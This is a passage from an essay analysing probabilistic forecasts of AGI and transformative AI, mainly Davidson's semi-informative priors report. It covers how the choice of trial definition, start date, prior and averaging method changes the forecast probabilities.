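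The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1/100 chance of success per trial and then sees 50 failures. The estimate drops to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson considers the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from 0.5 to 1 only raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 3.6% to 4.2%.

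### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability has the largest effect on the forecast. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for two start dates. The later date, 2000, is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a computer as powerful as a human brain, if the brain's computing power is estimated at $10^{15}$ operations a second.

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
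|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the bottom row, the start date makes no difference, because someone who always expected AGI to take a thousand years learns almost nothing from 64 years of failure. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought before research began that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures so far cannot justify such a low estimate.

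He looks for the right value in four groups of comparable cases. He most trusts the group of ambitious technologies that an established scientific field set out to build. The 11 successes he lists took a median of 75 years. To allow for the failures missing from the list, he assumes a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to a value of 1/300. Two other groups each give an upper limit. He sets one at 1/130 because developments that transformed work and society have been so rare. He sets the other at 1/100 so that the same method, applied to other technologies now under development, does not predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. The fourth group is unsolved mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in a given year, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

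Davidson calls all four arguments weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His reviewers suggested less flattering comparisons, such as the ancient ambitions of living forever, seeing the future and flying to the Moon, of which only the last has succeeded. There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice. A forecaster who chooses a first-trial probability today knows that decades of research have failed, and if this knowledge lowers the choice, the formula then subtracts for those failures again. (Epoch AI's guide gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

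### Researchers

A count of calendar years ignores how many people are working on the problem. In Davidson's count of research, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He derives this from Charles Jones's equation, with $A$ now the level of AI technology, the number of AI researchers $L$ in place of population, and a constant $\delta$:

$$\dot A = \delta L A^{\phi}$$

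Let $R$ be the total number of researcher-years to date. If $\phi$ is less than 1, dividing both sides by $A^\phi$ and adding up over time gives

$$\frac{A^{1-\phi}}{1-\phi} = \delta R, \quad \text{so} \quad A \propto R^{1/(1-\phi)}$$

Each 1% increase in total research therefore improves the technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if $\phi$ is 0.5. Bloom and colleagues measured a fall in research productivity, which is evidence that $\phi$ is below 1. Davidson also assumes that every 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

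He treats the 4.3% yearly growth of American research effort as typical and sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as it would from counting calendar years. That probability is about 1/1,270.

AI research has grown faster than that. Davidson's preferred figure is 11% a year, based on two decades of growth in the number of peer-reviewed AI papers. At 11%, a year contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as at 4.3%. The 64 years up to 2020 therefore count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years after that as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

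$$\frac{40}{299 + 159 + 40} \approx 8\%$$

The forecast doubles instead of rising two and a half times because faster growth also means more past failures. The result is fairly sensitive to the growth rate assumed for a typical field. If that rate is 8.6% a year, as it is for the fastest-growing fields in his data, the chance falls to about 5%.

### Computing power

For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount that anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure. He starts from what one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost 4.6 million dollars. That run therefore used about $4.6 \times 10^{17}$ times as much computation as one dollar would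 buy in 1956, which amounts to roughly 4,100 trials.

A 1% increase in computation should count for less than a 1% increase in research. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson counts one doubling of research as about five doublings of computation. If the chance of AGI in the first calendar year of research is set at 1/300, this gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run then costs 100 million dollars, and 13% if it costs 100 billion. Both figures assume that computation becomes a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036.

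He also sets the first-trial probability from biology, although this departs from his plan to ignore how anyone might build AGI. One version gives even odds of success by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, about $10^{24}$ operations. A more cautious version gives even odds only at $10^{41}$ operations, an estimate of the computation performed by all nervous systems over animal evolution, and starts counting at $10^{21}$, about two weeks of a human brain's activity. A third version spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between $10^{21}$ and $10^{41}$. Averaged over the low and high spending assumptions, the three versions give AGI a 12%, 18% and 22% chance by 2036.

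Surprisingly, the cautious evolutionary estimate gives a higher probability of AGI than the estimate based on the brain's 30 years of computation. This is because of the start date. GPT-3 used only about 300 times as much computation as the $10^{21}$ starting point, so the evolutionary version includes few failures that would lower its forecast. The lifetime version had already given AGI about even odds of arriving by 2020, so AGI's absence lowers that forecast more.

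| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The table shows Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036. He got the 15% for computation by giving equal weight to the three biological versions and the one based on research, so half of that figure depends on the late start date.

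### Percentages or amounts

A simpler method would treat each researcher-year, or each arithmetic operation, as a trial. Davidson finds that counting researcher-years this way, with Laplace's first-trial probability, gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejects this way of counting because of what it implies over longer periods.

If the number of researchers grows exponentially, most of the work done so far is always recent. A forecaster who counts researcher-years will therefore expect AGI within a fairly narrow range of dates, for example after about 50 years of research rather than 30 or 70. Davidson thinks nobody in 1956 knew enough to be that precise. His uncertainty about the effort required covers several orders of magnitude, and counting percentage increases in total effort gives each of them a similar chance. A worse problem with counting researcher-years is that, if AGI doesn't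 arrive in the expected period, the estimated chance of success in the next year stays just as high, even after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success.

He also objects to the idea that every absolute improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI. If that were true, each successive 1% improvement would be more likely to produce AGI than the last, and he sees no sign that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent in this way.

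Suppose the computation used in the largest training run grows fivefold every year. Under the basic formula, $1 - M_0/M_1$, the chance of AGI is $1 - 1/5 = 80\%$ within one year and $1 - 1/25 = 96\%$ within two. The table compares these results with two forecasts made from GPT-3 that count percentage increases in computation, starting from a dollar's worth in 1956.

| Measure and prior | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
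|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, flat prior | 80% | 96% | 99.2% |
| Percentage increases, flat prior | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Percentage increases, Davidson's prior based on research | 1.5% | 3% | 4.5% |

Nothing about AI justifies the top row's near certainty of transformative AI within three years. The formula counts a training run with five times as much computation as five times as many attempts, although it is still one run with one design. Switching from operations to percentages lowers the three-year chance by a factor of nine, and replacing the flat prior lowers it by a further factor of about two.

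The same choice explains most of the gap between these forecasts and those based on research across the whole economy. Counting total research effort, growing by 4.3% a year, gave a 66% chance of transformative AI within 25 years. Counting percentage increases in the same effort, with Davidson's first-trial probability, gives about a 6% chance of AGI.

If trials are measured as percentage increases in total research and the number of researchers stopped growing, there would be fewer trials every year because each year's work would be a smaller fraction of the total. Davidson thinks this is reasonable in the very long run, since it leaves a substantial chance that AGI takes thousands of years. A forecaster with good reason to believe that some amount of computation would almost certainly be enough for AGI should use another distribution, such as the even spread between $10^{21}$ and $10^{41}$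 operations.

### Combining the counts

Davidson's central estimate combines the three definitions of a trial, starting with a weight of 30% on each and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updates these weights to reflect the absence of AGI by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar-year count gives an 82% chance of no AGI by then and the researcher count about 65%, so the researcher count loses weight. If AGI is impossible, its absence was certain, so the weight on impossibility rises from 10% to about 13%.

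The combined chance of AGI is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For the period after 2036, he assumes that growth in the number of researchers slows from 11% to 4.3% a year and that spending on the largest training run stops rising. Changing several inputs at once gives a range of 1% to 18% for 2036. For the low figure, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, gives no weight to computation, and puts a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible. For the high figure, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates, and spending of $100 billion on the largest training run.

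Once the weights are updated on the absence of AGI so far, a higher first-trial probability can lower the forecast. With 20% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible and the rest on the calendar-year count, raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. This happens because a forecaster who expected quick success and did not see it should begin to suspect that success is impossible. Davidson takes this as a reason to avoid very high first-trial probabilities.

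Davidson acknowledges that the weights come from intuition. His 8% estimate for AGI by 2036 also leaves out anything a forecaster knows about current AI systems. For someone who was sure in 2021 that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025, the estimate falls to 4.6%.

### Was there a first trial?

One objection is that building AGI does not resemble drawing lottery tickets, because later work builds on earlier work. On this view, the chance of success must have been close to zero in 1957 and higher by 1970, yet in Davidson's basic model the forecaster's estimate of that chance is highest in the first year. Davidson discusses this at length in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of the academics who reviewed his report.

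Davidson answers in part that a forecaster can start the count later, from when success became possible. He also builds a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. If the chance of success within the first century stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The forecast rises because this model makes early success nearly impossible, which moves probability to later years. If the achievements must happen in order, the yearly chances after 50 years are within a factor of about two of the basic model's. Davidson concludes that the framework only has to produce a sensible distribution over the effort needed, even if its account of trials is false.

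These results depend on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. If a forecaster using Laplace's rule knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years, each would have a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, so the chance of completing all three by then would be only 0.8%. Davidson deliberately leaves out this kind of knowledge, but people who study AI claim to have it.

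In an online discussion of Epoch AI's guide, one commenter called the model useless. He argued that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event, and that its chance of success is no guide to the chance decades later. Another commenter cited Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for his light bulb's filament with about the same chance of success each time. The critic replied that Edison's search was only a short part of the history of electric light. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made one however long they tried. By the early 19th century, Humphry Davy had made crude electric lights, and others had patented designs some 40 years before Edison. On the critic's account, the chance was zero for most of history, then rose quickly as materials and knowledge became available.

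The critic is right about the light bulb, and 1/300 should not be taken as the real chance of building AGI in 1956. But the objection does not give a better forecast to someone who cannot tell how close the threshold is. That person can best read Davidson's figure as an estimate of the total effort required, with even odds of success within about 300 years of ordinary research. The objection is much stronger against anyone who keeps using the model when there is good evidence about the threshold.

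### What has happened since 2020

In his central estimate, Davidson assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036. With a hundredfold fall in the price of computation, that run would use about $6.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, nearly 22,000 times as many as GPT-3 used. If each 1% increase in computation counts as one trial, this growth amounts to about 1,000 trials in 16 years.

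Computation has grown much faster. GPT-3 used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and the largest published estimate for any model since is about $5 \times 10^{26}$. The number of 1% increases between them is

$$\frac{\ln(5 \times 10^{26} / 3 \times 10^{23})}{\ln 1.01} \approx 746$$

About three quarters of the trials he expected by 2036 had therefore taken place by 2026. His low assumption of 100 million dollars in spending implied about $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2036. Developers have almost reached that figure a decade early.

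At GPT-3's price per operation, a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would cost about 7.7 billion dollars. The fall in price that Davidson assumed would have reduced this to about 1.4 billion by 2026. So either a developer has already spent the billion dollars that he expected for 2036, or the price of computation has fallen faster than he expected.

The growth of the workforce is harder to check because each source measures something different. The figures available to Davidson ranged from 3% a year, for AI publications in the decade before 2019, to 21%, for attendance at the largest conferences between 2011 and 2018. Douglas and Verstyuk more recently estimated that AI papers and patents double about every ten years, which is growth of 7% a year. Counts of papers also leave out people at companies that keep their research secret. But the forecast is not very sensitive to this number.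 Growth of 7% instead of 11% lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 6%, and growth of 21% raises it to 11%.

The 746 trials also test the ways of counting. The table shows the chance that a forecaster in 2020 who knew only that GPT-3 was not AGI would have given to AGI arriving by the time a training run used $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

| Way of counting computation | Chance of AGI by $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations |
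|---|---|
| Operations, flat prior | 99.9% |
| Percentage increases, flat prior | 15% |
| Percentage increases, prior based on research | 7% |
| Percentage increases, even odds at 30 years of a brain's activity | 8% |
| Percentage increases, even odds at the computation of evolution | 13% |
| Even spread from $10^{21}$ to $10^{41}$ operations | 14% |

If AGI has not yet been developed, the forecast from counting operations was about as wrong as a forecast can be. The absence of AGI is only weak evidence against the other methods, which each gave this outcome at least an 85% chance, and it should change their forecasts very little. With the prior based on research, 746 failed trials lower the chance of success in the next trial from about 1/10,400 to 1/11,200. Under the even spread, failure so far raises the chance of success in the next tenfold increase from 4.4% to 5.2%, because fewer orders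 of magnitude remain.

The chance of AGI by 2036 now depends mostly on how much further computation grows. If the largest run stopped at Davidson's $6.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, about 260 trials would remain, and the prior based on research would give a 2% chance. If computation grew another ten-thousandfold, there would be about 930 trials and an 8% chance.

Some people now argue that AGI already exists. If they are right, the latest trials include a success, and there is nothing left to forecast. Davidson's definition is demanding, since it requires programs to match people at virtually every cognitive task, including running a company and conducting scientific research, without costing more. But he concedes that small changes in the definition would not affect his choice of inputs. The same forecasts of 4%, 8% and 15% could therefore apply to a slightly easier milestone that AI has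 already passed and to a slightly harder one that it hasn't.

### Research done by AI

All three of Davidson's definitions treat research as something that people do and computation as something they buy. This separation breaks down once AI systems write code and run experiments, because more computation then also means more researchers. He suggests combining the two in future work, so that a trial would be a 1% increase in

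$$L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is labour, $C$ is computation, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of labour.

The timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, adjusts research time for how much AI speeds up the work. If AI systems let researchers do two weeks' work in one week, that week counts as two. Two variants of the model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

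Its successor, the AI Futures Model, counts effort more explicitly. It combines coding by people and AI systems with the computing power available for experiments, then multiplies the result by "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. Each improvement in software takes more effort than the last, as in Jones's equation. The model is therefore consistent with Davidson's view that research should be measured relative to earlier research.

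To turn effort into a date, Davidson gives every 1% increase in effort the same chance of success and ignores what AI can do, whereas the newer model estimates how far current systems are from a milestone by extrapolating the length of the tasks they can complete. Its forecasts can therefore be much earlier than his, but they depend on whether those tasks represent the work that AI would have to take over. In January 2026, one of the model's developers put his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at the start of 2035. That was a year and a half earlier than the model's result, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. A year before, his median had been 2032.

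The definition of a trial determines how much automated research raises the forecast probability of AGI. Suppose AI systems suddenly made the world's annual AI research effort ten times as large. If cumulative effort had been growing by 11% a year, it would more than double in the first year. A forecaster who counts each researcher-year as a trial and uses a flat prior would raise the chance of AGI in that year from 10% to 52%. A forecaster who uses Davidson's first-trial probability and, like him, counts percentage increases in cumulative effort as trials would raise it from about 0.5% to 3.6%.

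Even 3.6% is probably too low, because AI systems that could do nine tenths of AI research would already be close to AGI, and neither count reflects this. Davidson notes a milder form of the same problem in his report. More people go into AI research partly because earlier research went well, but his framework treats them only as additional trials.

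## The same forecast under each measure

The forecasts that measure progress in researchers or computation are for AGI, and most start from a low first-trial probability. Those that measure it in years, births or output are for transformative AI and use the flat prior on the success rate. Comparing the two groups directly would therefore mix the effect of the measure with the effects of the different events and priors.

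To isolate the effect of the choice of measure, we apply $1 - M_0/M_1$ under each one to the same twenty years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2046. We assume that transformative AI has not arrived by the start of that period.

| Measure | Assumption | Chance, counting from the origin of our species | Chance, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The species is 250,000 years old | 0.008% | 22% |
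| Births | 118 billion so far, then 135 million a year | 2.2% | 22% |
| Doublings of yearly output | 17.3 so far, then 3% growth a year | 4.7% | 22% |
| Person-years | 1.7 trillion so far, then 8.3 billion a year | 9% | 30% |
| Cumulative output | The total has always grown by 3% a year and still does | 45% | 48% |

Other estimates of the same quantities change these figures only modestly. With 66 billion births so far, the chance rises from 2.2% to 3.9%. With Hanson's 27 doublings, the 4.7% falls to about 3%. Using the estimated total for cumulative output, about 7,600 trillion dollars, lowers the 45% to 40%, because that total includes a great deal of output from times when cumulative output grew by less than 3% a year.

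The highest chance is about 5,600 times the lowest when the count starts with our species, but only about twice the lowest when it starts in 1956. The measures therefore differ mainly in how much weight they give to the time before computers. Counting doublings or years from 1956 gives the same 22% chance because, if output grows steadily, every year contains the same fraction of a doubling. The start date hardly changes the forecast based on cumulative output, because most of that output is recent.

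### What moves the forecast

When progress is measured by cumulative output, the forecast is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2046 if the total doubles every 15 years (growth of 4.7% a year), 45% if it doubles every 23 years (3% a year), and 33% if it doubles every 35 years (2% a year).

But a change in economic growth takes decades to have its full effect on a cumulative total. If we start from the estimated 7,600 trillion dollars and change only the growth after 2026, the chance is 45% with 4.7% growth and 38% with 2% growth. Two forecasters who count output can therefore disagree this much about future growth and differ by only seven percentage points in their forecasts.

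The next table compares the doubling time with the other choices. Unless otherwise noted, the count starts with our species, the prior is flat, and output grows by 3% a year.

| Choice | Lower chance | Higher chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years or cumulative output | 0.008% | 45% | 5,600 |
| Counting years from the origin of the species or from 1956 | 0.008% | 22% | 2,800 |
| Counting doublings or cumulative output | 4.7% | 45% | 9.5 |
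| Counting doublings from the origin of the species or from 1956 | 4.7% | 22% | 4.7 |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 or a flat prior, for years since 1956 | 5.1% | 22% | 4.3 |
| Cumulative output doubling every 35 or every 15 years | 33% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Jeffreys prior or flat prior, for cumulative output | 26% | 45% | 1.7 |

Both enormous ratios come from counting Stone Age years at full weight. Without that weighting, the choice of measure still affects the forecast most, but a low first-trial probability can have about half as much effect.

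Davidson ran a similar comparison for AGI by 2036, starting from the 20% given by Laplace's rule and changing one input at a time. Moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 raised the chance from 7% to 43%. Different definitions of a trial gave chances from 14% to 71%. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/10,000 reduced the chance to about 0.1%. He concluded that the first-trial probability was the input most able to make the forecast very low, but he tested no start date before 1800 in that comparison.

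The measure also matters less when the first-trial probability is low, because the observed failures have less influence on the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson gets a 2.7% to 3.1% chance of AGI by 2036, whether he weights the years since 5000 BC by population, economic growth or technological progress.

### The view from 1700

One way to choose between the measures is to check how well each would have predicted a past change. The industrial revolution began in the second half of the 18th century. A forecaster in 1700 could have applied the formula to each measure to estimate the chance of such a change by 1800.

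This test alone would favour any measure that gives every event a high chance, so the table adds a period in which the event did not happen. It shows the chance someone in 1900 would have given to transformative AI arriving by the end of 2026, again assuming that it has not arrived by then. The calculation uses rounded figures from the Population Reference Bureau for births, from Eukaryote Writes Blog for person-years, and from Maddison for output. Both columns use the growth that followed, so they test the measures and not anyone's ability to predict growth.

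| Measure | Industrial revolution, 1700 to 1800 | Transformative AI, 1900 to 2026 | Chance of getting both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Births | 4% | 11% | 3% |
| Person-years | 7% | 29% | 5% |
| Doublings of yearly output | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Cumulative output | 7% | about 75% | 2% |

The last column multiplies the chance of an industrial revolution by the chance that transformative AI does not arrive.

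Counting years does very badly. The industrial revolution was about 100 times as likely under births as under years, and more than 150 times as likely under the other three measures. This is good evidence against giving every year since the origin of our species the same weight. The other four measures do almost equally well on the test of 1700. The second test counts against cumulative output, because someone using it in 1900 would have given three-to-one odds on an event that did not occur. Even so, the best and worst of the four differ by only a factor of about three over both tests.

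A forecaster in 1700 would also have had to predict growth. Output had grown by about 0.27% a year since 1400, and a forecaster who extended that rate and measured progress in doublings would have got 4% instead of 7%.

The test also has a selection problem, because we chose the industrial revolution knowing that it happened. By 1700 Isaac Newton had spent decades on alchemy, and the formula would have given discovering how to turn lead into gold in a furnace the same 7% chance as the industrial revolution. Hindsight can also make a bad method look excellent. Someone who counted years from the founding of the Royal Society in 1660 would have given the industrial revolution a 71% chance by 1800, but few people in 1700 would have had a good reason to choose that starting date for that event.

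Only a very long list of events could show which measure is more accurate. If one measure gives each event a 7% chance, another gives each 4%, and 7% is correct, we would need about 240 independent cases before we could expect the evidence to favour the right measure by ten to one. Davidson suggests collecting the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century and checking how well his method would have done, but he leaves this for future work. Such a list would be more informative than the industrial revolution alone, provided that it included predictions that have since been forgotten.

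### Bertrand's paradox

If history cannot identify the right measure, a forecaster still has to choose one, even with a neutral prior. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed why in 1889 with a problem about chords, which are straight lines between two points on a circle. He asked how likely a random chord is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

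If you pick the two endpoints at random on the circumference, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord, the answer is 1/4. All three methods give every possibility equal weight, but they describe the possibilities differently.

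The flat prior has the same difficulty. Suppose one forecaster claims to know nothing about how many years transformative AI should take, counting from 1956, and another claims to know nothing about how much economic output it should take. As the years pass without success, the first gives it a smaller chance in each new year, while the second gives it a steady 3% chance each year if cumulative output grows at 3% a year. They disagree even though both chose their priors to express ignorance, because a prior about output is also a prior about dates once we know how output grows over time.

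Changing from dollars to cents does no harm, because the formula depends only on a ratio. The trouble comes from changes that stretch one part of the scale more than another. If a forecaster replaces $M$ by some power of it, $M^k$, the flat prior gives

$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{M_0}{M_1}\right)^k$$

With $k = 1/2$, this is the formula for the Jeffreys prior, so using the Jeffreys prior on cumulative output gives the same forecast as using the flat prior on the square root of cumulative output. The prior and the measure are not fully separate choices, so two people who think they disagree about one may actually disagree about the other.

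The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem has an answer. If someone throws long straws at a circle on the floor from far enough away, the chance should not depend on the circle's exact size or position, and only 1/2 meets this condition. This answer works for straws, as anyone can check by throwing some, because we know something about how the chords arise. To solve the forecasting problem the same way, we would need to know something about how inventions arise.

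Davidson's project made him distrust priors whose main appeal is simplicity or symmetry. Under Laplace's rule, a month-old building would be expected to stand for about another month, but most buildings last much longer. Davidson therefore recommends basing the prior on comparable cases.

This helps with the prior but only partly solves Bertrand's problem, because we still have to choose how to measure progress in the comparable cases. Davidson lists how many years each ambitious technology took. Counting researcher-years instead might lead to a different prior for AI, and he suggests this as a topic for further research.

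### Reasons for preferring a measure

A good reason to choose a measure is that it tracks what causes the event. This test rules out using births to forecast asteroid strikes or calendar years to forecast inventions. It can also show that a number doesn't measure what the forecaster cares about. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of everyone who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime. He says he doesn't know how to turn this into the chance that it ends in ours. With births as the measure, the formula gives about an 8% chance over the next 80 years. But births do not cause nuclear wars, so 8% is a poor estimate of the danger, even if 7% is a fair estimate of the share of people who would be alive to see the end.

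Thinking about what causes transformative AI narrows the choice of measure but doesn't settle it. Economic output pays for research, which is a reason to measure progress by output, but it doesn't tell us whether to count dollars of output or doublings. The chance of transformative AI by 2046 is 45% if we count dollars and 4.7% if we count doublings.

A more direct test is whether every unit could have had the same chance of success. If so, the first half of the total must have been as likely to produce success as the second. The halfway point is around 123,000 BCE for calendar years, AD 200 for births, and the late 14th century for person-years and for doublings of output. A forecaster who uses any of these measures from the origin of the species has to believe that medieval and earlier people had about as good a chance of building transformative AI as everyone since. For cumulative output,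 the halfway point is in the early 1990s, which is much easier to accept. But about 30% of all output dates from before 1956, and that output had almost no chance of success either.

This is a strong argument for starting the count late, or at least for giving early units much less weight, but it does not show that the success rate has been constant since 1956. A year of research with today's computers may be far more likely to succeed than a year in the 1960s, or the easy discoveries may already have been made.

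Data quality is a weaker reason. We know the number of years since 1956 exactly and ancient births and output very poorly, but the errors in those totals change the forecast by less than a factor of two. The best-measured quantity can also be the least relevant. Davidson describes this trade-off for his three ways of weighting ancient years. Population is easier to estimate than GWP but is a weaker indicator of technology. Income per person in a leading country is the best indicator, and he used France because it has long records and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. The choice hardly mattered in his case, so he could leave it to the reader.

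Finally, a forecaster should not pick a measure because of the answer it gives. One check is to apply the measure to other things that have never happened. Counting cumulative output with a flat prior gives a 45% chance by 2046 to every invention not yet made, including commercial fusion power, a cure for ageing and a time machine, so someone who lists a hundred such inventions should expect about 45 of them within twenty years. This absurd result is a better objection to the 45% for transformative AI than any doubt about ancient GDP.

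Davidson considers the same objection to his own framework, using alchemy as an example. He would start the count much earlier, give more weight to the goal being impossible, and note how few people now work on it. These adjustments are sensible, but each one also lets the forecaster steer the result. Davidson acknowledges that he sometimes works backwards, using his sense of a reasonable probability of AGI to constrain the inputs. This is legitimate if it exposes an assumption that has absurd consequences in many cases. If the only objection to an assumption is that it makes AGI seem too likely or too unlikely, the forecaster already had a forecast and the framework adds nothing to it.

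### Averaging over measures

A forecaster who cannot choose between the measures might average their results. For the five measures counted from the origin of the species, the arithmetic mean of the chances of transformative AI by 2046 is 12%, and three quarters of that comes from cumulative output.

Another common method averages the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, by multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root. This gives 2.3%, because a single forecast close to zero pulls the result down sharply. Leaving out the forecast based on calendar years raises the ordinary average from 12% to 15% and the average of the odds from 2.3% to about 9%.

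Epoch AI faced this problem in a 2023 review that averaged five forecasting models, including Davidson's report and Erdil's essay on growth eras. The probability of AGI or transformative AI by 2050 ranged from 8% to 47% across the models. Epoch AI's staff weighted the models by how much they trusted each one, which gave an average of 27%. They warned that this average was sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of averaging.

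The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks that exactly one of the measures is correct and weights each by its probability of being correct. But those weights have to change as evidence comes in. Davidson shows why with a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, with each possibility equally likely at first. Someone who never changes these weights gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses, even though they think there is only a 50% chance that the button works at all. Each silent press should make a broken button seem more likely, and with that correction the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 44%.

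A measure that made transformative AI likely by now should lose weight if transformative AI hasn't arrived. Suppose someone in 1900 gave equal weight to births and cumulative output. By the end of 2026, the weight on output would have fallen from 50% to about 22%, and the combined chance of transformative AI in the following twenty years would be 11%, compared with 21% under the original weights. A forecaster using the flat prior can't make this correction for the whole of history, because the formula makes the event certain to happen immediately when the total so far is zero. The forecaster has to choose a date from which to compare the measures, which brings back the problem of the start date.

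Correlated measures create a different problem. Suppose we add total research effort and the rise in yearly output to the original five measures. These give chances of about 58% and 45% by 2046, so the ordinary average rises from 12% to 23%. But they add almost no new information. The rise in yearly output grows at the same rate as cumulative output, and research budgets come out of output, so an average with equal weights counts the growth of the modern economy three times.

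A better approach would divide the weight first between reasons for counting, and then between the measures that each reason supports. For example, time, people, resources and technology could get equal weight, with births and person-years splitting the weight for people, and doublings representing technology. The average for the original five measures is then 14%, and adding the rise in output and research effort under resources raises it only to 15%. Other divisions are possible, but dividing by reason first at least stops the forecast from depending on how many versions of the same measure someone thinks of.

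Davidson warns of a subtler kind of double counting. A forecaster might choose a high first-trial probability per year because AI research was likely to grow quickly. If the forecaster then counts researchers instead of years, the growth raises the forecast twice. Davidson tried to avoid this, but says anyone who has already allowed for the growth should give more weight to the count of calendar years.

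Averaging also has a large effect on the later part of the forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that when well-informed experts disagree, a forecaster should spread the probability over a wide range of dates, and that simply mixing the experts' forecasts would be a reasonable start. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

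Counting cumulative output by itself gives a range almost as wide, from about 4 to 78 years, with a median of 23. Mixing all five measures equally gives a 10% chance within 16 years, a 50% chance within about 420 years, and a 90% chance within some 250,000 years. The last figure is so large entirely because calendar years get a fifth of the weight. Ord's advice makes sense for experts who have each looked at the evidence and might be right, but it doesn't justify giving equal weight to a measure that treats a Stone Age year like a year of modern research.
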